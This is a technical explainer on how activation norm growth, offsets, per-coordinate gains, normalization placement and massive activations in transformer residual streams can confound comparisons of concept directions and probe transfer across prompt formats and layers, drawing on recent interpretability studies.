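# Activation norm and scale differences as confounds when comparing concepts across contexts

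## What is compared across contexts, and where scale enters

A large language model turns each token of its input, a word or piece of a word, into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what such a model computes internally, search these activations for concepts, such as whether a statement is true, a request is harmful or a review is positive. They often find that a single direction in the space of activations separates examples of the concept from counterexamples. To test how widely that direction applies, they compare it across contexts, which are the conditions under which they collect activations, such as a prompt format, dataset, token position or network layer. The activations of two contexts can differ in length, in average and in the spread of individual numbers for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these differences can make the contexts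 look more or less alike than they are.

A classifier trained on the activations of plain true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", may not detect the same thing when the sentence appears inside a chat or as a question for the model to answer. Two studies give different results. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained such a classifier on 800 true and 800 false statements in raw text and applied it to statements in the user's turn of a chat. In Qwen 3 8B, it ranked a true statement above a false one 99% of the time. In Llama 3.3 70B, it did so 92% of the time at layer 56, compared with a ceiling of about 98% for a classifier tested on the format it was trained on, and it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared bare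 statements with a template that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts about cities, the truth directions of the two formats were almost perpendicular, and a classifier trained on statements performed much worse on questions at certain layers.

Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement in both formats, whereas the template of Poulis and colleagues also instructs the model to judge the sentence. A model given that instruction may well compute something it does not compute when it only reads, so part of the disagreement could be real. Part of it could also come from scale, and telling the two apart requires specifying exactly what is being compared.

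### The activation vector and its norm

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a residual stream. At each token position, this stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation vector h is the value of the stream at one layer and one position. It has d coordinates, where d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B.

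The analyst has to choose which token position to read. Many use the final token, because attention lets it gather information from all the preceding text. The choice can change the result substantially. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe tested on role-play with personas who assert falsehoods scored 0.628 at the final token of the statement and 0.900 at the token that ends the turn.

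The activation norm r is the Euclidean length of h:

r = ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Dividing h by its norm r gives a vector u of length 1, so h = r·u. For example, the vector (4, 3) has norm 5 and direction (0.8, 0.6).

This split is useful because the information about a concept seems to be mostly in u. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained separate classifiers on h, u and the norm r for each concept, using seven models released in 2024 and datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The classifiers on u did about as well as those on h, while those on r stayed near chance. However, they trained and tested each classifier within one dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when norms differ between contexts.

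### Probe transfer and the similarity of directions

A probe is a linear classifier with a weight vector w and a threshold t. Its score for an activation is the weighted sum of the coordinates,

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

and it predicts the concept where the score exceeds t. The boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface perpendicular to w. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives the name "truth direction" to exactly this perpendicular.

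There is a simpler way to get a direction, which needs no training. The mean-difference direction is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones:

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

The two recipes can give different directions on the same data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explained why in their work on Llama-2. If some other feature varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression (the usual way of training a probe) tilts its weights to avoid the interference, but δ is not adjusted. Papers call both the probe's weights and δ a "concept direction", so readers have to check which one a paper compares.

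Probe transfer is the performance in one context of a probe trained in another, with its weights frozen. The natural yardstick is a native refit, a new probe trained and tested within the target context, which shows how much of the concept a linear classifier can read there at all. Performance usually means one of two numbers. Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

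AUROC = P(w·h₊ > w·h₋)

A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples well but backwards. AUROC ignores the threshold, and that matters as soon as scores shift between contexts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. (AUROC was lower on the second dataset too, so a shift in scores was not the whole story.)

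Near the top of its range, AUROC also changes little when the two classes' scores move closer together. If the scores of each class follow Gaussian curves of equal spread, with means d′ standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 can lose a third of d′ and still keep about 85% of its AUROC's margin above chance. The Llama result above fits this pattern. Under the same Gaussian assumption, its fall in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.92 corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 2.9 to about 2.0, a loss of about a third. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the two formats share the same direction and differ only by an offset in the scores. But adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so something besides an offset probably accounts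 for the loss in d′.

The other standard comparison needs no test examples. The analyst computes a concept direction in each context and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The lengths of a and b cancel. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies coloured shapes. One mean-difference vector separates squares from circles among the red objects, and another does so among the blue ones. The cosine between these vectors measures how similar the "shape" direction is for the two colours.

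They also connect the two comparisons with a formula. Use the red direction as a probe on the blue objects, and centre the blue activations on the midpoint between their own class means. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, then

error ≈ Φ(−‖δ_blue‖ · cos(δ_red, δ_blue) / (2σ_blue)),

where σ_blue is the standard deviation of the blue scores. With made-up numbers, if ‖δ_blue‖ is four times σ_blue, a cosine of 1 gives an error of 2.3% and a cosine of 0.5 an error of 16%. A higher cosine means better transfer here, provided that the ratio ‖δ_blue‖/σ_blue stays fixed and someone has already removed the offset.

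Outside these conditions the link is weaker, because movement perpendicular to w doesn't change a probe's scores. Tsatsos compared models rather than contexts within one model, but the geometry is the same. Between four base models and reasoning models distilled from them, the mean-difference direction for unsafe requests rotated by 30° to 35°, but the AUROC of the transferred probe changed by at most 0.011 on held-out prompts from the training dataset, and by between −0.015 and +0.042 on a second, independent dataset. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which also compares models, reports the stronger result that a transferred direction can work in the target model while pointing away from the target's own mean-difference direction. Direction alignment and transfer performance sometimes agree. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes from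 layer 26 onward had closely aligned weights and also predicted well on one another's activations, and both kinds of agreement were weaker between early and late layers.

### Four kinds of difference between contexts

Suppose the same statement produces the activation h in context A and h′ in context B, and that the model encodes truth in the same way in both. The two vectors can still differ. One formula covers the cases that matter for scale:

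h′ = c · s · D h + b

Here c is a factor common to all vectors, s is a factor that varies by example, D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and b is a single offset vector added to every example. All the factors are positive. The table applies each change separately to two-coordinate vectors for one true and one false statement. The numbers are made up.

| Change from A to B | True statement | False statement |
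|---|---|---|
| None (context A) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Common factor of 2 | (8, 6) | (6, 8) |
| Factor by example: 3 for the true one, 1 for the false one | (12, 9) | (3, 4) |
| Offset of (10, 0) | (14, 3) | (13, 4) |
| Factor by coordinate: 1 for the first, 10 for the second | (4, 30) | (3, 40) |

Multiplying all activations by the same factor changes their norms but leaves every u unchanged. Two layers can differ roughly in this way, because norms tend to grow with depth.

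Scaling each example by a different factor also preserves each u, but it changes how much each example weighs in an average. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation as the standard deviation of the norm divided by its mean. It was moderate at the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models and much larger in Gemma. The norm of a prompt's first token had a different distribution from the norms of other tokens.

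An offset moves every activation by the same vector, so the differences between activations stay the same. The true and false statements still differ by (1, −1), but both norms and both directions u have changed. Chat formatting appears to have this effect, among others. Sturgeon and colleagues report contrasts between groups of statements instead of raw scores because the chat template shifts the scores.

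A scale factor that varies by coordinate changes the shape of the representation. In the table, the difference between the two statements changes from (1, −1) to (1, −10), so the second coordinate dominates it. Residual streams do contain a few coordinates with values far above the rest.

The average norm is higher than in context A in every changed row, and it is exactly 10 both for the common factor and for the factor that varies by example. So an analyst who finds only that chat prompts have twice the norm of plain statements cannot yet tell which kind of difference is present. In real activations, several usually occur together.

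Many studies centre activations before comparing them, subtracting a mean from each one to remove the offset. The set of examples used to compute the mean affects what the comparison tests. Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset on its own mean and used probes without a threshold term. Poulis and colleagues subtracted the mean of the probe's training set. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, centred every topic within every conversation format separately, because they expected the offset to depend on the prompt and wanted to study the direction alone. They note that a probe built this way cannot score a single new conversation unless the right mean to subtract is known. Even with the offsets removed, their statement-trained probes worked well on short conversations that ended in the lie but poorly on longer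 ones where the lie came earlier.

### What "confound" means here

A difference in scale is a confound when it changes the result of a comparison even though the model encodes the concept the same way across contexts, or when it hides a difference in how the model encodes the concept.

The table contains an example of a false alarm. A probe with weights (1, −1) and threshold 0 scores the two statements in context A as 1 and −1 and classifies both correctly. After the offset, the scores are 11 and 9. The gap is still 2, but the probe now labels both statements true, so its accuracy drops to 50%.

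In a made-up example of false agreement, the mean-difference directions are (100, 1, 0) in one context and (100, 0, 1) in the other. Their cosine is above 0.999. If the first coordinate differs between the classes only because the true statements happen to be longer, the parts that concern truth are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Tsatsos found something similar in practice. Cosines on raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data in one model family because a few very large coordinates dominated them, and Tsatsos declined to interpret them.

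Whether two vectors that differ only in scale count as identical is partly a matter of choice. A factor on the whole vector is easy to ignore, because the model's normalization layers divide out the overall length before the next layer uses the vector. A factor on one coordinate is harder to ignore, because later layers multiply that coordinate by fixed weights, and a tenfold increase can change what they compute. An analyst can treat a single-coordinate factor as a nuisance when only reading out the concept, but not when studying what the model does with it.

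Some differences, however, cannot be explained by most scale effects. Probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative sentences about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Neither a common scale factor nor an offset can reverse a ranking. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to content, because the early layers mainly encode a direction whose relation to truth flips when the sentence contains "not".

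## Norm growth across layers and the model's normalization layers

When the two contexts are two layers of the same model, activations in the later layer usually have larger norms, because in most current models each layer adds to the residual stream and none rescales it. The model's normalization layers remove this difference before each computation, but it remains in activations that a researcher reads directly from the stream.

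### One block, step by step

A transformer layer, or block, contains two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. In the usual arrangement, called pre-norm, each sublayer works on a normalized copy of the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the block as four equations:

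a = Attention(Norm(h))

ĥ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(ĥ))

h_next = ĥ + m

In each block, the model normalizes a copy of the residual stream vector h, runs attention on the copy, and adds the result to the original, unnormalized h. It then does the same with the MLP, starting from the new sum. The model normalizes the stream itself only after the last block, just before computing its output.

Norm stands for RMSNorm in most recent models and for LayerNorm in many older ones:

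RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − h̄) / √(var(h) + ε) + β

Both normalizations work on one activation vector at a time. The term mean(h²) is the average of the vector's d squared coordinates, while h̄ and var(h) are the mean and variance of the coordinates themselves. (Subtracting h̄ differs from centring, which subtracts a mean taken over many examples.) The gain γ and the shift β are vectors that the model learns in training. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

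The average squared coordinate equals r²/d, where r is the activation norm. Since h = r·u, leaving out ε gives

RMSNorm(h) = √d · (γ ⊙ u)

and the norm r has dropped out. Multiplying h by a positive constant changes r but not u, so the sublayer receives the same input and computes the same output. The same holds for LayerNorm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) accordingly describes the size of the residual stream as close to free in the forward pass.

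Normalization removes the stream's length from the sublayer's input, but the sublayer adds its output to the unnormalized stream, where the length affects how far the update turns the stream. For example, suppose the stream is (4, 3) and the sublayer adds a perpendicular update of the same length, (−3, 4). The sum is (1, 7), so the stream turns by 45°. If the stream is (40, 30) instead, the sublayer produces the same update, but the sum is (37, 34) and the stream turns by less than 6°. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the sublayer cannot correct for this. Normalization has discarded each token's norm, so the weights can match the size of the stream only on average across tokens.

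### Why the norm grows

Adding an update f changes the squared norm as follows:

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖²

The last term is always positive, so the norm shrinks only if f points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh it. Figliolia and Millidge argue that updates are unlikely to do this consistently in a space with thousands of coordinates. Positive correlation between f and h is more natural because each sublayer computes f from h.

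This explains why the norm grows, but not how fast. Updates of a fixed length would make the norm grow with the square root of their number if they were all perpendicular, and linearly if they all pointed the same way. Exponential growth requires the updates to get longer as the norm of the residual stream grows. This doesn't happen automatically in a pre-norm model, because the model rescales the input to every sublayer to a standard length.

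Training seems to make activation norms grow exponentially across layers. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters and tracked the variance of their activations. In the pre-norm models, the variance rose roughly linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially later.

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner found that activation norms grow exponentially across the layers of trained models. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and recorded the norm at every layer and token position. They excluded the beginning-of-text token from their averages because its norm followed a very different curve. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the norm fell towards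 the last layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

They then tested whether the growth came from the weights or depended on the stream's contents. They fed random vectors of a standard size into each MLP, and between layers 30 and 43 the outputs grew at the same rate as the real ones. In the attention sublayers, the matrices that turn inputs into outputs also grew with depth at about the same rate as the actual outputs. Both results suggest that the weights account for much of the growth. But the random vectors didn't represent real activations well, because they activated about four times as many MLP neurons and produced much larger outputs.

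Their preferred explanation is that normalization makes old features hard to delete. To delete a feature v from the stream, a layer would have to write −v at exactly the right length, but normalization removes information about that length from the layer's input. It may be easier to write new features 4.5% larger at each layer and let the old ones fade. They presented this as a guess, and commenters doubted that the growth needed a functional explanation. One argued that exponential growth or decay is expected in any system that repeatedly applies similar steps. Another suggested that training might change later layers more than earlier ones, but withdrew the simulation meant to support this. It is also unclear whether training penalizes the growth. Many training runs penalize large weights (weight decay), which would suggest that growth brings some benefit. But many also exempt the gain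 γ, and a larger gain can enlarge a sublayer's output without incurring a penalty.

Later measurements cast some doubt on the idea that deletion is hard. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model had outputs that pointed partly against the stream, which the team interpreted as erasing. The cosine turned positive around the middle, and later layers reinforced what was there. The stream can still grow while layers erase from it; a hypothetical update 0.4 times as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.1, would lengthen it by about 4%. These results weaken the explanation but don't refute it, because a cosine with the whole stream doesn't show whether a layer has removed any particular feature.

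### How much growth to expect

At 1.045 per layer, the norm grows by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 over 48 layers. This extrapolates the measured rate to the whole model; over the 36 steps from layer 5 to layer 41, the factor is about 4.9. If an early layer writes a component of length 5 into a stream of norm 100 and no later layer changes it, the component falls from 5% of the norm to about 0.6% by the end, when the norm is about 830. The developers of the Kimi models call this shrinking share "dilution", according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

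The rate of norm growth varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, the norm rose 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small (a factor of 1.111 per layer), 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B (1.077) and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base (1.326). The Qwen factor can hold for only a few layers, because over all 36 it would compound to about 26,000. Measuring the norm at the two layers an analyst wants to compare is therefore more reliable than using a published growth rate.

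The norm of the residual stream can also keep growing while the layers' contributions shrink relative to it. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the stream's norm grew quickly while the norms of the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs grew roughly as fast as the stream for most of the depth.

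Researchers disagree about whether the growth is a defect. Figliolia and Millidge designed a network that tracks the norm separately, so that each layer mainly changes the direction. Standard models in their experiments reached norms up to 120 times larger, and the new design trained to a lower loss, with the largest gains in the deepest models. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, instead scaled down each block's input and scaled up its output. This gave the stream 4 to 100 times the variance of a comparable standard model and also lowered the loss. Both designs control how much each layer contributes relative to the stream. That control may explain the improvement, and a large norm may be neither good nor bad in itself.

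Some recent models don't use the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from 2026, groups its layers into eight blocks and forms its hidden states as learned weighted combinations of earlier outputs. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to such a model.

### The gain changes what the model reads

Normalization removes the activation's overall length, but the gain γ then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. With gains of 0.05 and 1, for example, a made-up activation of (30, 4) reaches the sublayer in the ratio 1.5 to 4. The first coordinate dominates any cosine computed from the raw vector, even though the second is larger in the sublayer's input.

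Each sublayer in each block has its own gain γ, so no single rescaling of the raw activations gives the input that every sublayer receives. γ alone also doesn't determine how much each coordinate affects a sublayer, because the sublayer next multiplies γ ⊙ u by a weight matrix W, and the result depends only on the product W diag(γ). Doubling one entry of γ and halving the matching column of W leaves the computation unchanged. Interpretability software often merges the gain into W for this reason.

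Srivastava and Kanan examined the gains of 16 language models from nine families. The gain before the MLP tends to grow and change direction with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow one shared, nearly steady rise across layers, and the change in direction comes from the remaining 1%. On their two-dimensional map, the gain vectors of successive layers trace an arc of about 143°. The angle between the vectors themselves is smaller, since the angle between two vectors with only positive entries cannot exceed 90°.

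The paper interprets the pattern as a code for each layer's depth, but this remains a hypothesis. Because W can offset γ, a rising gain doesn't prove that later MLPs respond more strongly to the stream. For comparisons between layers, the 1% matters more than the shared rise, because the shared rise scales every coordinate equally, while a few coordinates with their own gains can make two layers read the same vector u differently.

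### Where the model normalizes

The placement of the normalization layers determines how fast the norm can grow and whether it affects a sublayer's output. In the table, F is an attention or MLP sublayer.

| Arrangement | One step | Does F receive the overall scale of h? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(h + F(h)) | Yes, but Norm resets the scale after every step | The original Transformer (2017) |
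| Pre-norm | h + F(Norm(h)) | No | Llama, Qwen |
| Peri-norm | h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | No | Gemma 2 |
| Reordered norm | h + Norm(F(h)) | Yes | OLMo 2 and 3 |

Gemma 2 adds a second norm to the output of each sublayer. If that norm gives every update about the same variance β₀, Kim and colleagues reason, then the variance of the stream grows by about β₀ per step:

Var(h_next) ≈ Var(h) + β₀

In peri-norm models, variance grows linearly with the number of steps and the norm grows roughly as the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the steps only about doubles the norm. In experiments, activations grew far more moderately in peri-norm models than in pre-norm models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) draws the same contrast.

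But the output norm also has a learned gain, so β₀ need not stay constant. Figliolia and Millidge warn that later layers can learn a larger gain, which increases their influence and can make the norm of the stream grow quickly. Aparin and Gaintseva also measured a wide spread in the lengths of Gemma's activations, despite the extra norms.

Kim and colleagues group OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 because both normalize sublayer outputs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) notes in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that, unlike Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and 3 don't normalize sublayer inputs. Their sublayers read the raw residual stream, so multiplying h by 2 can change what happens inside F, for instance at the MLP's nonlinear step. The output norm removes only an overall scale factor from the result.

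Reblitz-Richardson also shows that an analysis can easily miss the output norm. The aim was to find which parts of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write to the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. In a pre-norm model, the activation at a later layer is the sum of the initial token embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs. In OLMo, the sum came to 3.05 times the true value because the calculation used the heads' outputs before the output norm, when they were about three times too large.

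The error passed a check that required the sum to be at least 90% of the true value but set no upper limit. Multiplying each contribution by γ/√(mean(x²) + ε), the factor that the norm applies to the whole sublayer output x at that token, reduced the sum from 3.05 to 0.9999 times the true value. The correction also raised the share of the signal attributed to the MLPs from 0.23 to 0.384. Gemma 2 normalizes its sublayer outputs too, so attributions in that model need the same correction.

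### Raw projections at two layers are in different units

A common way to follow a concept through a model is to project each layer's activation h onto a unit vector v for the concept and plot v·h. The GPT-2 XL arithmetic shows why this plot can mislead. If an early layer writes a component of length 5 along v and nothing changes it, the projection stays at 5 through all 48 layers, even though the component shrinks in the normalized copy that each sublayer reads. If the model instead keeps the concept at 5% of the stream's norm, the projection grows about eightfold, from 5 to about 41, even though the concept's share of the normalized copy stays the same.

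Dividing each projection by the layer's typical norm puts the two layers on a common scale. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, where they trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, on all layers at once. They divided the squared error by the variance so that the layers with the longest activations wouldn't dominate training. They also subtracted each layer's mean over the dataset before computing cosines between activations at adjacent layers, and gave norm growth as the reason. But a cosine already ignores length. The subtraction removes the part of the activation that all tokens share, and this shared part can make two layers look alike regardless of the text.

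In a pre-norm model, normalization removes only the overall length, so an offset or a factor on single coordinates still reaches the next computation. Norm differences between tokens can also affect a comparison that ignores each layer's overall scale. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, averaged activations over the tokens of each passage and compared the layers of sixteen models with a similarity measure that doesn't change when a whole layer is multiplied by a constant. In fifteen models, the layers were more alike than they would be if each layer's update were unrelated to the others. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern only after they divided each token's activation by its norm before averaging. The norm of its first token spikes to 11 times the usual level at layer 7, which had given that token too much weight in the average.

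## Massive activations: a few tokens with very large norms

Like Gemma 3 12B, which has a spike at the first token, most large language models have a handful of tokens with much larger norms than the rest through most of the layers. The extra norm comes from a few coordinates and has almost nothing to do with what the text means. Two contexts can therefore look very different, or misleadingly alike, depending on whether the sample includes such a token.

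### The definition by magnitude

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, discovered these large activations by running short sentences through Llama 2 7B and looking at every coordinate of the residual stream at a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values stood out. The largest was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median magnitude of 0.2. They were all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In Llama 2 70B, some values exceeded 15,000.

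"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" gives a deliberately loose definition of the term. A single coordinate value counts as a massive activation if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer.

The definition applies to single coordinates, but many comparisons depend on the norm of the whole vector. If the ordinary coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution with median magnitude m, an ordinary token has a norm of about 1.48·m·√d, or 95m for d = 4,096. A single coordinate of 1,000m then makes a token's norm about 10 times that of its neighbours, and one of 10,000m makes it about 100 times. Real activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the true ratios are somewhat lower.

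Massive activations appear at only a few tokens, unlike outlier coordinates, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained a massive activation.

The values of massive activations barely depend on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages during a forward pass left the model's predictions almost unchanged. Setting them to zero destroyed the predictions and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering datasets from 69% to 37%. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but only as constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider set of models. Using the averages again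 did almost no harm, while setting the values to zero ruined the predictions of Llama and Mistral models but hardly affected GPT-2, Phi-2 or OPT.

### How the value enters and leaves the residual stream

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them and the MLP in layer 31 of 32 removes them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers.

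The massive activation persists through the middle layers without being rewritten, because layers only add to the residual stream and the middle layers add values at least hundreds of times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or a few sublayers largely cancel it by adding roughly the same amount with the opposite sign. The first token's norm therefore jumps at one early layer, while the norms of other tokens grow steadily. In Qwen3 8B, the jump falls between layers 6 and 8, so it affects any comparison of those two layers that includes the first token.

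The MLP can produce such a large number because it multiplies two projections of its normalized input x:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. If it changes little, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of x, and the result is quadratic. In Llama 2 7B, the output in each affected coordinate k comes close to

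MLP(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s·x)²

where λ_k is a large constant and s is a unit vector that all the affected coordinates share. Doubling the overlap between x and s quadruples the output. Because s is shared, the affected coordinates spike together, and the constants λ_k fix the ratios between them. Most tokens overlap very little with s, so nothing unusual happens to them.

The first token overlaps strongly with s because of its position. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every item in the vocabularies of the seven models as the first token. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed in training. The same items rarely developed massive activations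 at later positions. Full stops and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they are in nearly the same situation as a first token.

Other models follow a different pattern. Owen and colleagues found that the largest values kept rising with depth in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3, and rose in several steps in the middle layers of Falcon 2 11B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report that massive activations reappear in the last two layers, which seems to contradict the disappearance described above. The two findings may be compatible, because the sublayers that cancel the value must produce outputs of the same size.

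### A sparse, nearly constant vector

Normalization turns a token with massive activations into a vector with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. In Llama 2 13B, the first token holds two massive activations, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781 in one measurement. These two values alone give the token a norm of about 1,490. RMSNorm without its gain divides by this norm and multiplies by √5,120, which turns the two values into 61 and 38. A typical coordinate of magnitude 0.4 shrinks to 0.02. In an ordinary token, whose norm is about 42 by the Gaussian estimate, the same coordinate would become 0.68.

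Since the large entries keep nearly fixed ratios, different tokens end up as nearly the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that cosines between such tokens in Llama 2 7B varied before the second layer and approached 1 after it. Shi and colleagues saw the same stability across unrelated inputs in Qwen3 4B. That model doesn't add a special token at the start, so a shared first token can't explain the result.

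An analyst who compares two contexts at such a token will therefore find close agreement, whatever the texts are about. The first token also can't attend to anything after it, so its activation holds no information about the rest of the text.

### How this supports attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Each attention head scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight therefore has to go somewhere, even when none of the tokens has information useful to the head. A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key, and the head can learn queries that match it.

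In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 onward, attention concentrated on the tokens that carry them. These sink tokens added almost the same vector to every token that attended to them, but ordinary tokens don't take on their huge norm as a result.

However, sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text received over 30% of the attention on average. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

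| Variant | Largest activation value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention head, set by the current activation | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

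Sinks became more common with the bounded function, although the largest value fell by 96%. Training only on late positions increased the largest value tenfold but removed most sinks. An attention map is therefore a poor test for massive activations, and measuring each token's norm directly is safer.

### Where the accounts of the origin disagree

The 2026 papers agree that an early MLP writes the massive activations in most trained models, but they differ on how it does so and sometimes on which layer it is.

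Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to a single layer in each of ten models. In that layer, the gain of the RMSNorm before the MLP amplifies the first token far more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it again. When they removed this RMSNorm from Qwen3 4B, the massive activations became smaller but remained. When they removed the MLP, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded later. The second result means that other layers can produce large values too, which fits the single-layer account poorly.

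Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, the first token entered the MLP of the second layer with a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in magnitude everywhere else. To test whether this coordinate was the trigger, they took random vectors, moved the largest entry of each to coordinate 894, and fed them to the MLP. The output then contained massive activations, with values up to about 400. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 0 or 1742 instead did not produce massive activations. They found a trigger coordinate in all six models they examined, but it was a different coordinate in each, and in some models its value had to be strongly negative.

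They also dispute the assumption behind the formula with λ_k and s, that SiLU changes its input little. If it held, the cosine between SiLU's input and output for the first token would be close to 1. They measured 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ 32B. Their own derivation doesn't need the assumption. As the trigger value x grows, SiLU passes some of the MLP's neurons and shuts off the others, and the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. Both accounts therefore predict quadratic growth, and they would largely coincide if s pointed mostly along the trigger coordinate. The gain that Shi and colleagues emphasize could explain why that coordinate is large.

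The disagreement about the layer where massive activations first appear is harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, whereas Mao and colleagues place it at the second layer in a DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B. Mao and colleagues count a value as massive if it is over 100 and only 10 times the median of the MLP's output, so the two teams may have detected different stages of the growth. Shi and colleagues agree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues on layer 7 for Qwen3 8B.

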